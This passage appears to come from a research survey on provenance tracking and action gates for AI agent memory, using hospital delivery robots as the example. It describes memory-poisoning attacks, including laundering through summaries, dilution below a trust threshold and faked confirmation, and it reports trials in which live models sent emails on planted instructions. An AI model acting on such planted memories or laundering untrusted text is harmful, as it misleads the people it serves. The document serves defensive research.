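Ouyang and Hou ran chains of one, two, three and five links, and the label survived in all but the five-link chain. They did not run a four-link chain, so the value for the fourth link comes from the formula. On Tuesday morning Robot 4 retrieves the entry at link 1, which still has its external label. A robot that joined the fleet months later would retrieve the rule at link 5 as fully trusted, and anything software derived from that rule alone would be trusted too.

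A higher threshold makes the label easier to lose. At $\tau=0.50$ the label was lost by the third link, while at 0.10 it survived all five. A threshold that works well for a single summary may therefore be much too high for a summary of summaries. With coarse weights, the label survived at every chain length and every threshold below 1.

Real scores may not fall this way. Each weight compares an entry only with its immediate parent, so a chain of close paraphrases might score 0.9 at every link and never lose the label. A summary that merges 40 entries might score low against each of them at the first link. Ouyang and Hou didn't measure a real scoring model on such chains, so the table shows how the threshold works but can't be used to predict how long a label would last in a hospital.

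### The three-attack test

Ouyang and Hou ran three attacks against an agent with no defence, one with signatures and a log, and one with the full system. Two of the attacks imitate published attacks on agent memory. In the AgentPoison-style case, the poisoned entry comes from a writer with no registered key. In the MemoryGraft-style case, the entry arrives by a route the agent accepts, such as a tool result, and the agent signs it. The third is their own laundering attack.

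| Defence | AgentPoison-style | MemoryGraft-style | Laundered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and log | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures, log and lineage | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

In the bottom row, the software traced each of the two signed entries to an external ancestor. An action gate, a check outside the language model, then refused the sensitive action.

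Ouyang and Hou built the test harness themselves and scripted it, so the attacks always use the same text and no live language model decides what to do. They ran the test 1,000 times with identical results, which shows that the software is repeatable but doesn't make the attacks more varied. The test shows that signatures alone leave a gap and that a recorded parent can close it. It doesn't test the scoring method or a long chain of summaries, because the full system used coarse weights and the laundered text passed through only one summary.

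They also tested a workflow that resembles the hospital's. In one session, an agent summarises an outside vendor's document and stores the summary under the user's name. In the next session, it retrieves only the summary and may propose sending an email. With signatures alone, the scripted version treated the summary as trusted, with no parents, and sent the email. With lineage, the summary was marked external, with one parent, and the gate blocked the email.

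Ouyang and Hou then ran this workflow with live models. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which estimate the underlying rate from a small number of trials.

| Model | Email sent with no defence | Email sent with lineage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 20 trials each | 25% (11% to 47%) | 0% (0% to 16%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 10 trials each | 20% (6% to 51%) | 0% (0% to 28%) |
| GPT-5.2, 10 trials each | 0% | 0% |

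For each of the first two models, the intervals overlap, so these runs can't establish how much lineage reduced the risk. GPT-5.2 never attempted the email under any defence, so its results provide no evidence either way. In a separate single run of the three attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, none succeeded even without a defence, probably because the user's request gave the model no reason to act on the planted text.

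There is little independent evidence. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete chain of provenance, and few systems that report protecting their records against tampering.

### Can the record survive summarising?

The argument for provenance holds only if the record of an entry's origin survives summarising. Ouyang and Hou looked for ways to defeat their own system, found three, and confirmed each with scripted cases.

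If the agent saves a summary without naming its sources, the graph has no link to carry the label from them to the summary. MemLineage can fill in the list of sources automatically from the agent's most recent search, but an agent like ReMEmbR's can search three times before it writes anything, and the results of the earlier searches might never reach the list. Text that a vision model reads directly from a sign isn't a search result, so the robot's software would have to store it as an entry before passing it to the summariser.

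An attacker can dilute the hostile text's influence by surrounding it with trusted material until the text's weight falls below the threshold. With $\tau=0.30$, the system refused an action when an external parent had a weight of 0.50 but allowed it when the weight was 0.20. This dilution could also happen by accident on a busy day on the ward, if the summariser condensed the sheet along with dozens of ordinary observations.

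**Long chains.** Repeated summarising can reduce a link's weight until the label disappears, as it did at the fifth link above.

All three lead to the same default. When no parent exceeds the threshold, the formula returns 0, the safest and most permissive label. Ouyang and Hou defend this by arguing that the software shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that an attacker who suppresses the evidence gets a trusted entry. For a robot carrying medicines, it would be better to treat missing evidence as a reason to stop.

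They tested a stricter setting for each failure, and it blocked the attack each time. They worked out the drawbacks of these settings on paper, using four harmless tasks.

| Failure | Strict setting | Cost on the four harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared parents | Refuse sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents | Blocks an instruction that the user saved directly |
| Diluted influence | Count every recorded parent with a weight above 0 | None |
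| Long chains | Use a lower threshold for summaries of summaries | None |

The blocked task matters in a hospital. The ward manager's linen order came straight from her and has no parents, so the strict setting would refuse it until she confirmed it again or somebody linked it to a trusted entry. A narrower rule might avoid this by refusing only the parentless entries that a summariser wrote, since a person's order can reasonably have no parents but a summary must have a source. The summariser would need its own key, because in the two-session test it wrote under the user's name, which would make its summaries look like direct orders.

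The lack of any drawback in the other two rows is only limited reassurance, because none of the four tasks involved a long summary of mixed material. If every parent with a weight above 0 counts, a scoring model that gives small positive scores to irrelevant entries will produce nearly the same labels as the coarse method, and most overnight summaries will be labeled external again.

Some memories don't have separate entries to link. Lin and colleagues describe a system that stores what it learns by repeatedly updating a single matrix of numbers, so tracing a false fact would require evidence of which updates produced it. They also cite experiments in which a model made different decisions when it used its saved internal state than when it reread the same visible text, because the saved state still carried information from its original context. A list of text entries would be an incomplete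 record of memories like these.

The origin can therefore survive any amount of rewording if ordinary software lists everything that went into each summary, counts all of it when assigning trust, and treats any summary without a list as untrusted. If a model estimates which inputs count, the origin may be lost. Counting every input leaves the robot with many untrusted memories, but a fleet could limit their number by sorting entries by origin before summarising them. One overnight run would cover only what the robots themselves sensed, and could record as trusted that Robot 2 called the main lift and it didn't come. A separate run would cover signs and overheard speech, and its line about staff approval would stay marked as external.

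## Authority: which sources may direct a physical action

Suppose the fleet summarises signs and sensor readings separately, and Robot 4 retrieves a claim that staff have approved the loading-dock door, labelled as coming from an outside source. The label alone doesn't prevent the robot from acting on the claim, so the hospital still needs a rule about how robots may use claims with that label.

A sensible rule lets the line inform a plan but not authorise an action. The sheet justifies testing the main lift before relying on it, but not taking medicines into the yard. Authority here means the right to direct a particular action. Trust is the expectation that a source is correct, and a source can have either without the other. The fleet trusts Robot 4's laser scanner about distances, but the scanner has no authority over where the medicines go. The pharmacist may send a box to the third floor,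 but she can't change which doors the robots use. A visitor who shouts that the corridor is flooded has no authority over the robot, but the robot should still slow down and look.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats authority as a property of each stored item, separate from provenance. It adds a property called actionability, which records whether the item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to carry out. One example is a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. A provenance record alone would not catch this problem, because the credential's origin may be clear. The paper surveys 435 works and finds more research on storing and retrieving such information than on governing it.

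*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a command more narrowly still, as an instruction that comes from somebody with authority over the agent and calls for behaviour now. A standing rule adopted earlier authorises behaviour without commanding it. Other text that looks like an order is only evidence, perhaps of a scam. Otherwise, whoever writes what the agent reads would decide when it acts. On this definition, the ward manager's linen order from March lets robots use the back entrance but doesn't send one there on any given day. To change the rule, she would have to amend it the same way she created it.

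### Rules that only the model reads

The easiest way to apply such a rule is to write it in the prompt. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) does this with a rule about time. Its robot's prompt includes an instruction to treat the latest observation as current evidence and earlier tool results as history. This probably reduces accidental errors, but it is weak protection against an attacker because the model may follow the hostile text instead. In tests by Dash and colleagues, some hostile text still reached memory even when it was in blocks marked as untrusted.

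WhisperBench, a set of 108 test cases from July 2026, provides similar evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it for *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* to test whether one hostile email can plant a false memory in a software assistant without the user noticing. They conclude that existing defences, including content tagging, reduce injection without eliminating it. This is weak evidence about tagging in particular, because they give no separate figure for it. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside material still stored the false memory 49% of the time. They still recommend provenance tags, along with user confirmation for sensitive writes, as controls in the agent's own software.

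Ordinary software can apply the rule after the model has written its plan. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) treats the plan as a proposal that a separate layer may reject. The persuasiveness of hostile text doesn't affect this kind of action gate, because the gate checks only the text's provenance label.

The gate itself needs protection. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a gate that takes its policy only from the user's own words, which it authenticates on arrival so that no later summary can change them. The gate's keys have to stay out of the agent's reach, which may require a sandbox if the agent can run code on the same machine. The gate also covers only what the user states. If the pharmacist says "take whatever route the notice gives", the notice determines the route, and the route is unprotected until somebody authenticates the notice's source.

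### MemLineage's gate

Ouyang and Hou wrap each retrieved entry in markers that carry its identifier and trust label. When the model proposes a sensitive call, a gate finds the entries mentioned in the call's arguments and takes the worst label among them. The gate reads the markers directly rather than relying on the model to report which entries it used. It then returns one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | What happens |
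|---|---|---|
| Allow | No untrusted entry is behind the call | The call runs |
| Deny | An untrusted entry is behind it | The software refuses the call and tells the agent why |
| Require-User | Same | The agent waits for the user to decide |
| Strip-and-Retry | Same | The software removes the untrusted entries and asks the model again |
| Repair-and-Retry | An unauthorised source set a sensitive value, and a trusted source offers another | The software replaces that value, logs both sources and retries |

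The operator chooses in advance which of the last four verdicts the gate uses.

Matching entries to arguments could be difficult on a robot, because a planner may turn "the loading-dock door" into coordinates that don't match the text of any entry. An account number, by contrast, appears in a payment exactly as it appeared on the bill.

The gate also has a finer rule, which sets authority for each parameter of a call. In the banking example, a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user may set the recipient of a transfer. An outside to-do item may sit in the same prompt, but it can't set the recipient. Let $X$ be everything in the model's input, $v_j$ the value proposed for parameter $j$, and $A_j$ the kinds of source allowed to set that parameter. A gate that judges the whole context allows a sensitive call only if

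$$\max_{e\in X}\mathrm{trust}(e)\le 1,$$

where higher numbers are less safe, as before. A gate that judges parameters allows the call if

$$\mathrm{source}(v_j)\in A_j\quad\text{for every governed } j.$$

Under the whole-context rule, one photographed sign in the input would block every delivery. The parameter rule would block only deliveries in which the sign had set a parameter that signs are not allowed to set.

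Ouyang and Hou compared the two rules on 13 legitimate actions (bank transfers, emails, file access and calls to web services) whose context mixed trusted and untrusted sources. The whole-context rule allowed none of them. The parameter rule allowed 9 and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. The action it refused in the banking version was supported only by outside evidence, and this was probably true of all four actions it refused.

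Ouyang and Hou designed these scripted cases, so the 9 of 13 result shows how the rule works rather than how often it would succeed in practice. The rules gave the same results on an earlier set of four harmless workflows, because none combined a sensitive action with an untrusted source. A robot with a camera would have mixed sources nearly all the time.

They also ran the gate in AgentDojo with GPT-5.3-Codex on six pairs, each combining one of three banking tasks with one of two attacks. In a second run, they deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat records in tool results as trusted instructions.

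| Defence | Attacks that worked, default agent | Tasks completed, default agent | Attacks that worked, gullible agent | Tasks completed, gullible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip-and-Retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair-and-Retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

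With the default agent, the gate's apparent benefit against attacks comes from a single pair. The result is clearer with the gullible agent, where the 95% Wilson intervals for 6 of 6 (61% to 100%) and 0 of 6 (0% to 39%) don't overlap, although the six pairs were built from three tasks and aren't really independent trials. Refusing the calls alone left the gullible agent no more useful than it was with no defence. Removing the untrusted text helped, but 31 calls were blocked over the six pairs.

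Repair did best, but it had the advantage of taking its trusted replacement values from the benchmark's own correct answers, which stood in for something like a bank's invoice system. A hospital would have to build the equivalent, perhaps a signed list of approved doors. Repair is also riskier for a route than for a payment. Changing the recipient of a transfer leaves the amount valid, but changing only the door in a route through the yard leaves the other waypoints outdoors. A robot should instead discard the plan and make a new one from the trusted value.

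### A gate for remembered failures

Li (2026), in *CoreSense*, built a gate for robots that recall earlier failures before acting. It treats a recalled episode as evidence, however closely it resembles the current situation. Each claim is a tuple

$$b_j=(c_j,v_j,s_j,t_j,\sigma_j,w_j,\pi_j).$$

In the sheet's claim that the main lift is broken, the thing claimed, $c_j$, would be the lift's status, and its value, $v_j$, would be "broken". The source $s_j$ is text in the scene, $t_j$ is Monday at 15:10, and the scope $\sigma_j$ is the main lift. The weight $w_j$ measures how much support the claim provides, and $\pi_j$ points to the camera frame. Two claims conflict if they concern the same thing, have overlapping scope and give incompatible values.

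The gate makes four checks in a fixed order:

1. **Scope.** Does the claim concern this task and this object? A note about the kitchen lift drops out here.
2. **Source.** A current observation from an authoritative sensor can settle an older disagreement. A claim that a model derived can't silently override direct or historical evidence.
3. **Time.** Is the claim still valid? Monday's sheet may be out of date by Tuesday.
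4. **Contradiction and support.** Do the remaining claims agree, and is there enough evidence for the action?

If evidence is stale or incomplete, the gate has the robot observe again. If a serious conflict remains, it abstains or escalates to a person. It returns "proceed" only for an action that has support and no unresolved conflict. This would work well for the lift, since Robot 4 would press the button and observe what happens.

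Li measured two types of error. An unsafe proceed is a "proceed" answer when the right answer was to hold back, measured as a share of all cases where holding back was right. Over-blocking is any answer other than "proceed" in a normal case.

| Test | Unsafe proceeds | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Cable handling, same memory without the gate | 20% | 0% |
| Cable handling, with the gate | 0% | 0% |
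| Labelled robot episodes, same memory without the gate | 40% | 20% |
| Labelled robot episodes, with the gate | 0% | 0% |
| Raw video, with the gate | 0% | 100% |
| Arm telemetry, protective stops | 0% | 36.1% |
| Arm telemetry, loss of grip | 16.7% | 69.7% |

The cable and labelled-episode tests gave the gate structured records, so they check whether the rules do what Li intended. The cable test had 60 queries in six constructed conditions. The labelled-episode test had 80 queries drawn from recordings of real robots, but the gate received the dataset's labels, not the video.

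Once a model had to interpret video, it classified only 22 of 40 episodes correctly, and the gate blocked all 20 normal ones. Li then allowed a second camera view and let the robot proceed if the model was at least 80% confident in both views. With this rule, the gate blocked 60% of the normal episodes but let 30% of the faulty ones through. With a threshold chosen on separate recordings, it again blocked every episode. The model's stated confidence was evidently a poor guide to whether it was right.

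Current, speed and temperature readings from a small industrial arm did better for protective stops, catching every one in the test while letting most normal operation continue. The same approach largely failed for loss of grip, so a signal that works for one hazard may not work for another.

CoreSense never commanded a physical robot, and Li built both the system and the benchmarks. The tests covered faults and conflicting evidence but included no attacker, so they don't show whether the gate would stop the sheet's false claim of staff approval. The gate catches a false claim when other evidence contradicts it, but no sensor will contradict this one. The outcome would depend on how the gate's source rules treat text on a wall.

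### Memory as context in PHILIA

PHILIA, the household assistant in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, follows a simpler rule. It uses every retrieved memory as context for planning, never as a direct command or the only source of truth about the physical scene. If a user once said they prefer sugar-free drinks, PHILIA may retrieve that preference when later asked for afternoon tea. It then looks at what is on the table and sends the robot a structured request. Before the robot moves, separate software checks authorisation, asks for confirmation where needed and makes sure the robot is ready.

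This rule is easy to adopt because it doesn't need provenance, and it would stop a stored sentence alone from moving a robot. But a false memory could still shape a legitimate request. The pharmacist did ask for a delivery, so a check on who made the request would pass even if the choice of door came from the sheet. The rule must also cover the values inside the request.

PHILIA would make that easier because its agent plans with named places that an operator has marked on the map, while the coordinates stay in the robot's own software. A door's name can pass unchanged from a memory entry to a command, so a gate could match the two. The agent couldn't choose the yard as a destination if the operator had never marked it.

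PHILIA runs on real Astribot S1 robots, but its tests measured how well it routes requests. With the deployed model, the router rejected all 115 utterances that weren't meant for a robot, but it identified the right robot in only 83% of the 65 requests that explicitly mentioned one. A hospital should therefore run its gate after the software chooses a robot, or an order for Robot 4 could authorise Robot 1 to act.

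### A policy for the loading-dock door

A parameter rule for the hospital could look like this:

```
action:              leave the building with cargo
governed parameter:  door
may set the door:    facilities office, by a signed order naming
                     the robot, the door and an end time
may inform the plan: any source
no valid order:      discard the plan and replan with the usual doors
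no usual route:      wait in a marked bay and call the pharmacy
```

The result depends on where the choice of door came from.

| Source of the choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Current signed order from the facilities office, naming Robot 4 and the dock door | Proceed if the doorway is clear |
| The same order after its end time | Use the usual doors and ask the office to renew it |
| The pharmacist's delivery order, which names no door | Deliver by the usual doors |
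| The pharmacist saying "use the loading dock" | Pass her request to the facilities office |
| A voice in the corridor claiming to be from the facilities office | Call the office on its own line |
| The sheet, or a summary that draws on it | Test the lift, and keep the usual doors |
| Robot 2's observation that the lift didn't come | Test the lift, and keep the usual doors |
| An entry with no recorded source | Keep the usual doors and report the entry |

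On Tuesday, the planner proposes the dock door. The gate traces that value to the overnight summary, which is labeled external, and discards the plan. Robot 4 goes to the main lift and calls it. If the lift comes, the sheet has delayed the medicines by perhaps a minute. If it doesn't, the robot waits and calls the pharmacy, and someone there can carry the box upstairs or ask for an order.

If staff really did approve the door, the second outcome is over-blocking. How much that matters depends mostly on how fast the facilities office can sign an order.

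The rule should apply to any path that crosses the doorway, even if the plan doesn't mention the door. Otherwise, a plan that uses coordinates could send the robot into the yard without triggering the rule.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a design in which the system sets a memory entry's authority by its origin when it writes the entry, and only corroboration can raise that authority later. According to the paper, the design stopped every attack tested without blocking any legitimate use. A hospital using this design would need to count four robots that photographed the same sheet as one source, and it would need to ensure that agreement among robots, however many, never counts as approval to use a door.

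### Actions that cannot be undone

MemLineage's retries all happen before a call runs, which suits robots because a robot can't take back a box of medicines it has handed to the wrong person. For robots in particular, Ding and colleagues raise the question of which beliefs may authorise an irreversible motor command.

Most deliveries mix reversible and irreversible steps. A robot can easily drive back from the lobby, but it may not be able to return through a door that locks behind it. A hospital could therefore let the robot use uncertain memories during the drive, but apply the strict rule just before the doorway.

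That requires a gate that runs at each step. *ETA* (2026) proposes one for robots that carry out household and similar tasks. At time $t$, the agent writes a command $c_t$ using the current observation $o_t$ and its working memory $m_t$, and an interface releases an action

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\mathrm{dispatch}(c_t) & \text{if } \mathrm{gate}(c_t,o_t,m_t)=\text{pass},\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

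The gate checks the command's provenance, authority and format, and any evidence the action requires. The agent plans each step only after the result of the previous one has entered its memory, so the check at the dock door would use what the robot sees there, and an order that expired during the trip would no longer be valid.

Judging steps one at a time can miss harm that builds up over the whole trip. Every ten metres of corridor may be reversible while a vaccine in the box slowly warms. The policy would need a time limit for the cargo as well as a rule for the door.

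Physical safety limits are a useful secondary safeguard. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that filters on a robot's movements reduce unsafe actions without identifying the attack behind them. Such filters wouldn't help much here, because Robot 4 could carry the medicines into the yard slowly and without touching anybody.

### When refusing is dangerous

Every verdict except "proceed" leaves the robot where it is, which may be in front of a fire exit or halfway into a lift. An arm that stops while holding a heavy load may be more dangerous than one that finishes putting it down. Li excludes from the CoreSense evaluation what people and controllers do after an escalation, so its low rates of unsafe proceeds don't measure the danger of stopping. A gate for robots needs a safe fallback for each state the robot can be in, such as "clear the doorway, then wait".

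Refusal also delays the task. Let $p$ be the probability that an instruction is false, $L_a$ the loss from acting on a false one and $L_r$ the loss from refusing a true one. Acting has the lower expected loss only if

$$p<\frac{L_r}{L_a+L_r}.$$

Suppose losing the medicines would do 50 units of harm and an ordinary delay would do 1. The robot should then act only if the chance that the instruction is false is below about 2%. If a patient is waiting and the delay would also do 50 units of harm, the limit rises to 50%.

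An attacker can exploit this by adding "urgent" to the sheet. Urgency should therefore be a governed parameter too, set by a doctor or pharmacist rather than read from the sheet. The probability $p$ is also hard to estimate when an attacker chooses which instructions the robot sees. In a real emergency, sending a person may be better than relaxing the rule for a robot.

Stop commands need almost the opposite policy. A robot that stops for a stranger usually does less harm than one that ignores a stranger's warning, so a hospital might let anyone stop a robot but only staff restart it. Someone could abuse this to delay deliveries, which is a reason to log each stop and limit it to one robot, as PHILIA does.

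The speed of an authority check also matters for stop commands. PHILIA sends explicit stop commands straight to the robot without planning. Its quickest routing stage took about a millisecond, whereas a full agent turn that used a robot tool took a median of 25 seconds. Checking a signature adds very little to that millisecond, but waiting for a language model to judge whether the speaker has authority could delay the stop until it is useless.

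The gate may also fail. If it blocked every action whenever it couldn't reach the list of current orders, the whole fleet would be stranded. A better fallback might let robots finish deliveries through their usual doors and block only the governed actions.

### Do the rules leave a useful robot?

The argument for provenance includes the claim that rules based on origin can block harmful actions and leave the robot useful. Blocking harmful actions is easier than keeping the robot useful, and a low attack success rate can be misleading evidence that the rules do both, since a robot that never moved would score perfectly. *Utility Under Attack* points out that this rate doesn't reveal excessive blocking.

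How useful an agent remains under these rules varies mainly with how finely the rule separates sources. Label checks roughly halved the number of tasks completed by Costa and colleagues' basic planner. Rules that gave the whole context a single label allowed none of the 13 actions that drew on mixed sources, while rules applied to individual parameters allowed most of them. All of this evidence comes from software agents, and much of it is scripted.

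There appears to be no published trial of a provenance defence on a physical robot under attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists defences and the settings in which their developers tested them. It lists only a simulation with several robots for a gate that checks the provenance of claims and verifies them independently. Developers have tested other kinds of defence on real machines, including one that detects tampering with a military ground robot's communications, so hardware trials are possible. Shen and colleagues did attack a physical robot arm, but they were testing message security, which doesn't determine who may direct an action.

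The claim is therefore plausible for actions like using a door, where a hospital can name the parameter and list the few people entitled to set it. It is much less certain for a request such as "tidy the ward", because nearly every value comes from what the robot sees, including labels on boxes and notes on cupboards, and a strict rule would make the robot ask about each one. A hospital could test the door rule fairly easily by putting up false notices during a week of ordinary deliveries. It would need to count the late deliveries as well as the trips into the yard.

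## Truth: when a correctly labelled source is wrong

The hospital's rule for the loading-dock door accepts a current signed order from the facilities office, which relies on the last claim in the argument for provenance, that a trusted origin is good enough evidence to act on. But there are at least four ways an entry can mislead a robot even with a valid signature, a complete lineage and an accurate trust label.

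| What goes wrong | In the hospital | What the record correctly shows | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | An officer means to approve the kitchen door and selects the dock door | The facilities office signed the order | A second officer who knows the plan |
| Compromised account | A thief with the officer's password orders Robot 4 through the dock door | The office's account signed the order | A call to the office |
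| Changed world | The office approves the dock door on Monday, and contractors dig up the yard on Tuesday | The approval, with its date and end time | A look at the yard |
| Staged scene | Somebody wedges the lift open on the third floor, and it doesn't come when Robot 2 calls | Robot 2 called the lift and waited | The lift's fault log |

The sheet beside the lift is also staged, but software can recognise writing and store it as a stranger's claim. The wedged lift involves no writing. Robot 2 observes it correctly, and the observation gets the fleet's most trusted label. The mistake comes later, when a planner concludes that the lift is broken.

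Judging statements by their origin can also lead a robot to reject true ones, such as an accurate anonymous notice. A fair test of provenance tracking therefore has to count the true statements it excludes as well as the false ones it admits.

### Plain false statements

In *Utility Under Attack*, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi ran such a test on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company makes for software agents. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each answer in a long chat history. Aegis retrieved 15 entries per question, and a language model had to answer from those entries or abstain.

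For 120 of the questions, another model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it. For example, one user had 20 music playlists, but the false entries gave the number as 15. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the store. They contained no commands or trigger phrases, and nobody tuned them against the search software.

Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries took an average of three of the 15 places.

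Aegis screens the content of everything it stores, but it rejected none of the 360. The same screening caught 83.2% of attacks in a standard test of hidden instructions, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. (The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which is for a version without the language-model check.) Aegis's failure to reject any of the 360 is further evidence against relying on inspection when an entry is written. To detect that 15 is wrong, a filter would need the user's actual playlist count.

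### Ranking by origin

Aegis also uses provenance when it ranks entries. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of an entry $m$ for a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(m)=w_s\cos(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m),$$

where $\tau$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted material. An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the weights that Aegis shipped with ($w_s=0.60$, $w_t=0.15$), that margin is 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect and accuracy was 31.7%.

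Karunanidhi then changed the weights to $w_s=0.45$ and $w_t=0.35$, which widened the margin to 0.544. The test used two more versions of the store to see how this change affected honest material from untrusted sources.

| Untrusted entries in the store | Accuracy without ranking by origin | Accuracy with the wider margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false statements | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false statements, plus harmless entries that no question needs | 31.7% | 70.0% |
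| No false statements, but all the evidence the questions need | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is inflated, because removing the harmless entries also removed clutter. The last version had no attacker, and the ranking still excluded the evidence for all 120 questions. But the model abstained in 96.2% of its answers.

The wider margin excluded more of the honest strangers' evidence than of the attacker's. In the first version of the store, false entries still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places, or about 1.3 of every 15, while in the last version the honest evidence filled none. An attacker can word a statement to match the expected question, but a stranger who happens to know the answer has no reason to.

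Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries can come from untrusted material, but hasn't built this. A limit of three entries in 15 would have let in every false entry in this attack, and a limit of one might have kept a false entry and excluded a true one.

These results come from one personal assistant's memory system, and the attacker never adapted to the defences. Still, a hospital robot that uses signs to learn where the bathrooms are has the same problem as the last version of the store, because the evidence it needs has an untrusted origin.

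### Storing a claim as a claim

In Aegis, the trust level changed an entry's rank, but the entry's text still looked like any other conversation. Another option is to change what the entry states. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared several memory systems on this point. Software first generated the facts of fictional users' lives, with dates and sources, and a language model then wrote chats and emails containing them, so the correct answers existed before the text did.

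Spencer ran 14 questions, one per user, three times each (42 trials) to test whether the assistant would assert a false claim planted in the user's incoming messages. One of the stores records an outsider's statement only as a claim linked to the person who made it. With this store, the assistant asserted none of the planted claims. With two stores that condensed everything into plain statements, it asserted planted claims on two of the 14 questions. With a full transcript of the messages, it asserted none, probably because every email still had its sender attached. So the benefit seems to come from keeping the source with the statement, much as ObsMem does when it stores reports separately from observations.

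A weaker version of the idea, storing a plain statement marked "unconfirmed", failed because the assistant still asserted the statement. One planted claim also got through as a recorded event, that the user had received a renewal notice for $890. In the hospital, "Robot 1 read a notice approving the dock door" would similarly be a true record, but a planner without proper checks might act on the notice.

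The 42 trials repeat 14 questions, so they provide less evidence than 42 different questions would. If the assistant failed on each question with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{14}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 19%. The difference between no failures and two in 14 could also be due to chance. Spencer, who has released a memory library based on this work, acknowledges both limits and notes that the attacks weren't adaptive.

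Spencer's and Karunanidhi's results are compatible. The false claims in Spencer's experiment came from identifiable outsiders, which gave the model a reason for caution, while those in Karunanidhi's imitated the user's conversations. Neither experiment tested a trusted source that was wrong.

### What the TMA-NM proof covers

Spencer cites a stronger result from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* by Louck (2026), whose TMA-NM design, mentioned earlier, sets an entry's authority by its origin. Louck considers three ways to launder an untrusted origin: the agent paraphrases the text, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker plants several entries that seem to confirm one another. Louck calls a defence "malleable" if any of these raises an entry's authority without real consent from a trusted source or the user.

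The proof concerns a small model of an agent's memory, with three slots and at most two sessions. A program checked every state the model can reach and established three things:

1. If the gate decides by an entry's content, or by a lineage link that software derives from the content, some sequence of steps lets an untrusted entry cause an action.
2. If the software doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing, the same failure is possible.
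3. If authority follows origin, and only two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user can raise it, the failure occurs in none of the 3,270 reachable states.

Louck extends the third result towards memories of any size with an argument done partly by hand. A complete machine-checked proof doesn't exist yet.

The first result shows that an attack can get past these defences, though they may still stop many others. The result covers only some kinds of lineage. TMA-NM gives any derived entry the worst label among its inputs, much as MemLineage does when it counts every parent fully. Louck accepts that a lineage system that carried origins forward this way would be an instance of TMA-NM. The proof is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that software should count every input.

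In tests with eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with Louck's version of a lineage defence. That version stopped attacks that used false confirmation, but not those that used paraphrasing or repetition by a tool. No attacks succeeded against TMA-NM, which also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed. The user had to approve an action once if it relied on an unconfirmed value from an untrusted source.

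All of this assumes correct labels. It limits who may cause an action but doesn't check whether a trusted source is right. The gate's published rule requires two sources only if an untrusted entry is behind the proposed value. So if a mistaken officer or a thief with a password directly orders a trip to the dock door, the gate allows it. For actions that are hard to undo, the hospital could require a second source for trusted orders too.

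### When sources agree

A second source helps only if it could have disagreed. Suppose the main lift is out of order on 5% of days, and a report that it is broken is ten times as likely when it really is. If $n$ independent sources report a fault, then

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times 10^{\,n}.$$

The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. One report raises the probability to about 34%, and two independent reports raise it to 84%. If four robots photograph the same sheet and the software counts the photographs as independent reports, it calculates a probability of 99.8%. The probability should still be about 34%, because there is only one report.

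Lineage can expose many of these cases. Let $O(e)$ be the set of original entries from which an entry $e$ descends. Two entries $a$ and $b$ share an origin if

$$O(a)\cap O(b)\neq\varnothing.$$

If Robot 3's route note and the overnight summary both descend from Robot 1's entry about the sheet, the software should count them once.

The four photographs are harder, because each robot made its own original entry and the sets don't overlap. The lineage has to go back one step further, to the sheet itself, which software could identify by its place and wording. An attacker could get around this by taping copies beside other lifts, so a cautious design would count all anonymous notices with the same claim as one source. The hardest case is a nurse who reads the sheet and tells Robot 3 that the lift is broken. The record starts with her words, so the robot would have to ask her how she knows.

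Louck requires independent sources to have separate keys and separate administrators, and to share no earlier source of data. In one test, an attacker controlled two trusted sources under the same administrator. The attack succeeded 67% of the time when the software only counted sources, but checking who ran them stopped it every time. An attacker who controlled two independent sources still succeeded 67% of the time despite the check, and requiring three sources stopped that attack. Louck doesn't know how often routine actions have even two independent sources. For example, a hospital's facilities office and its building software may well take their information from the same maintenance database.

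### Voting over random samples

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses agreement among the stored entries. The software signs every legitimate entry and ignores unsigned ones. For each question, it retrieves 20 signed entries and takes five random samples of five entries each. The language model answers once from each sample. A second model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict decides which answer the agent gives.

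If one of the 20 entries is hostile, a draw of five misses it with probability

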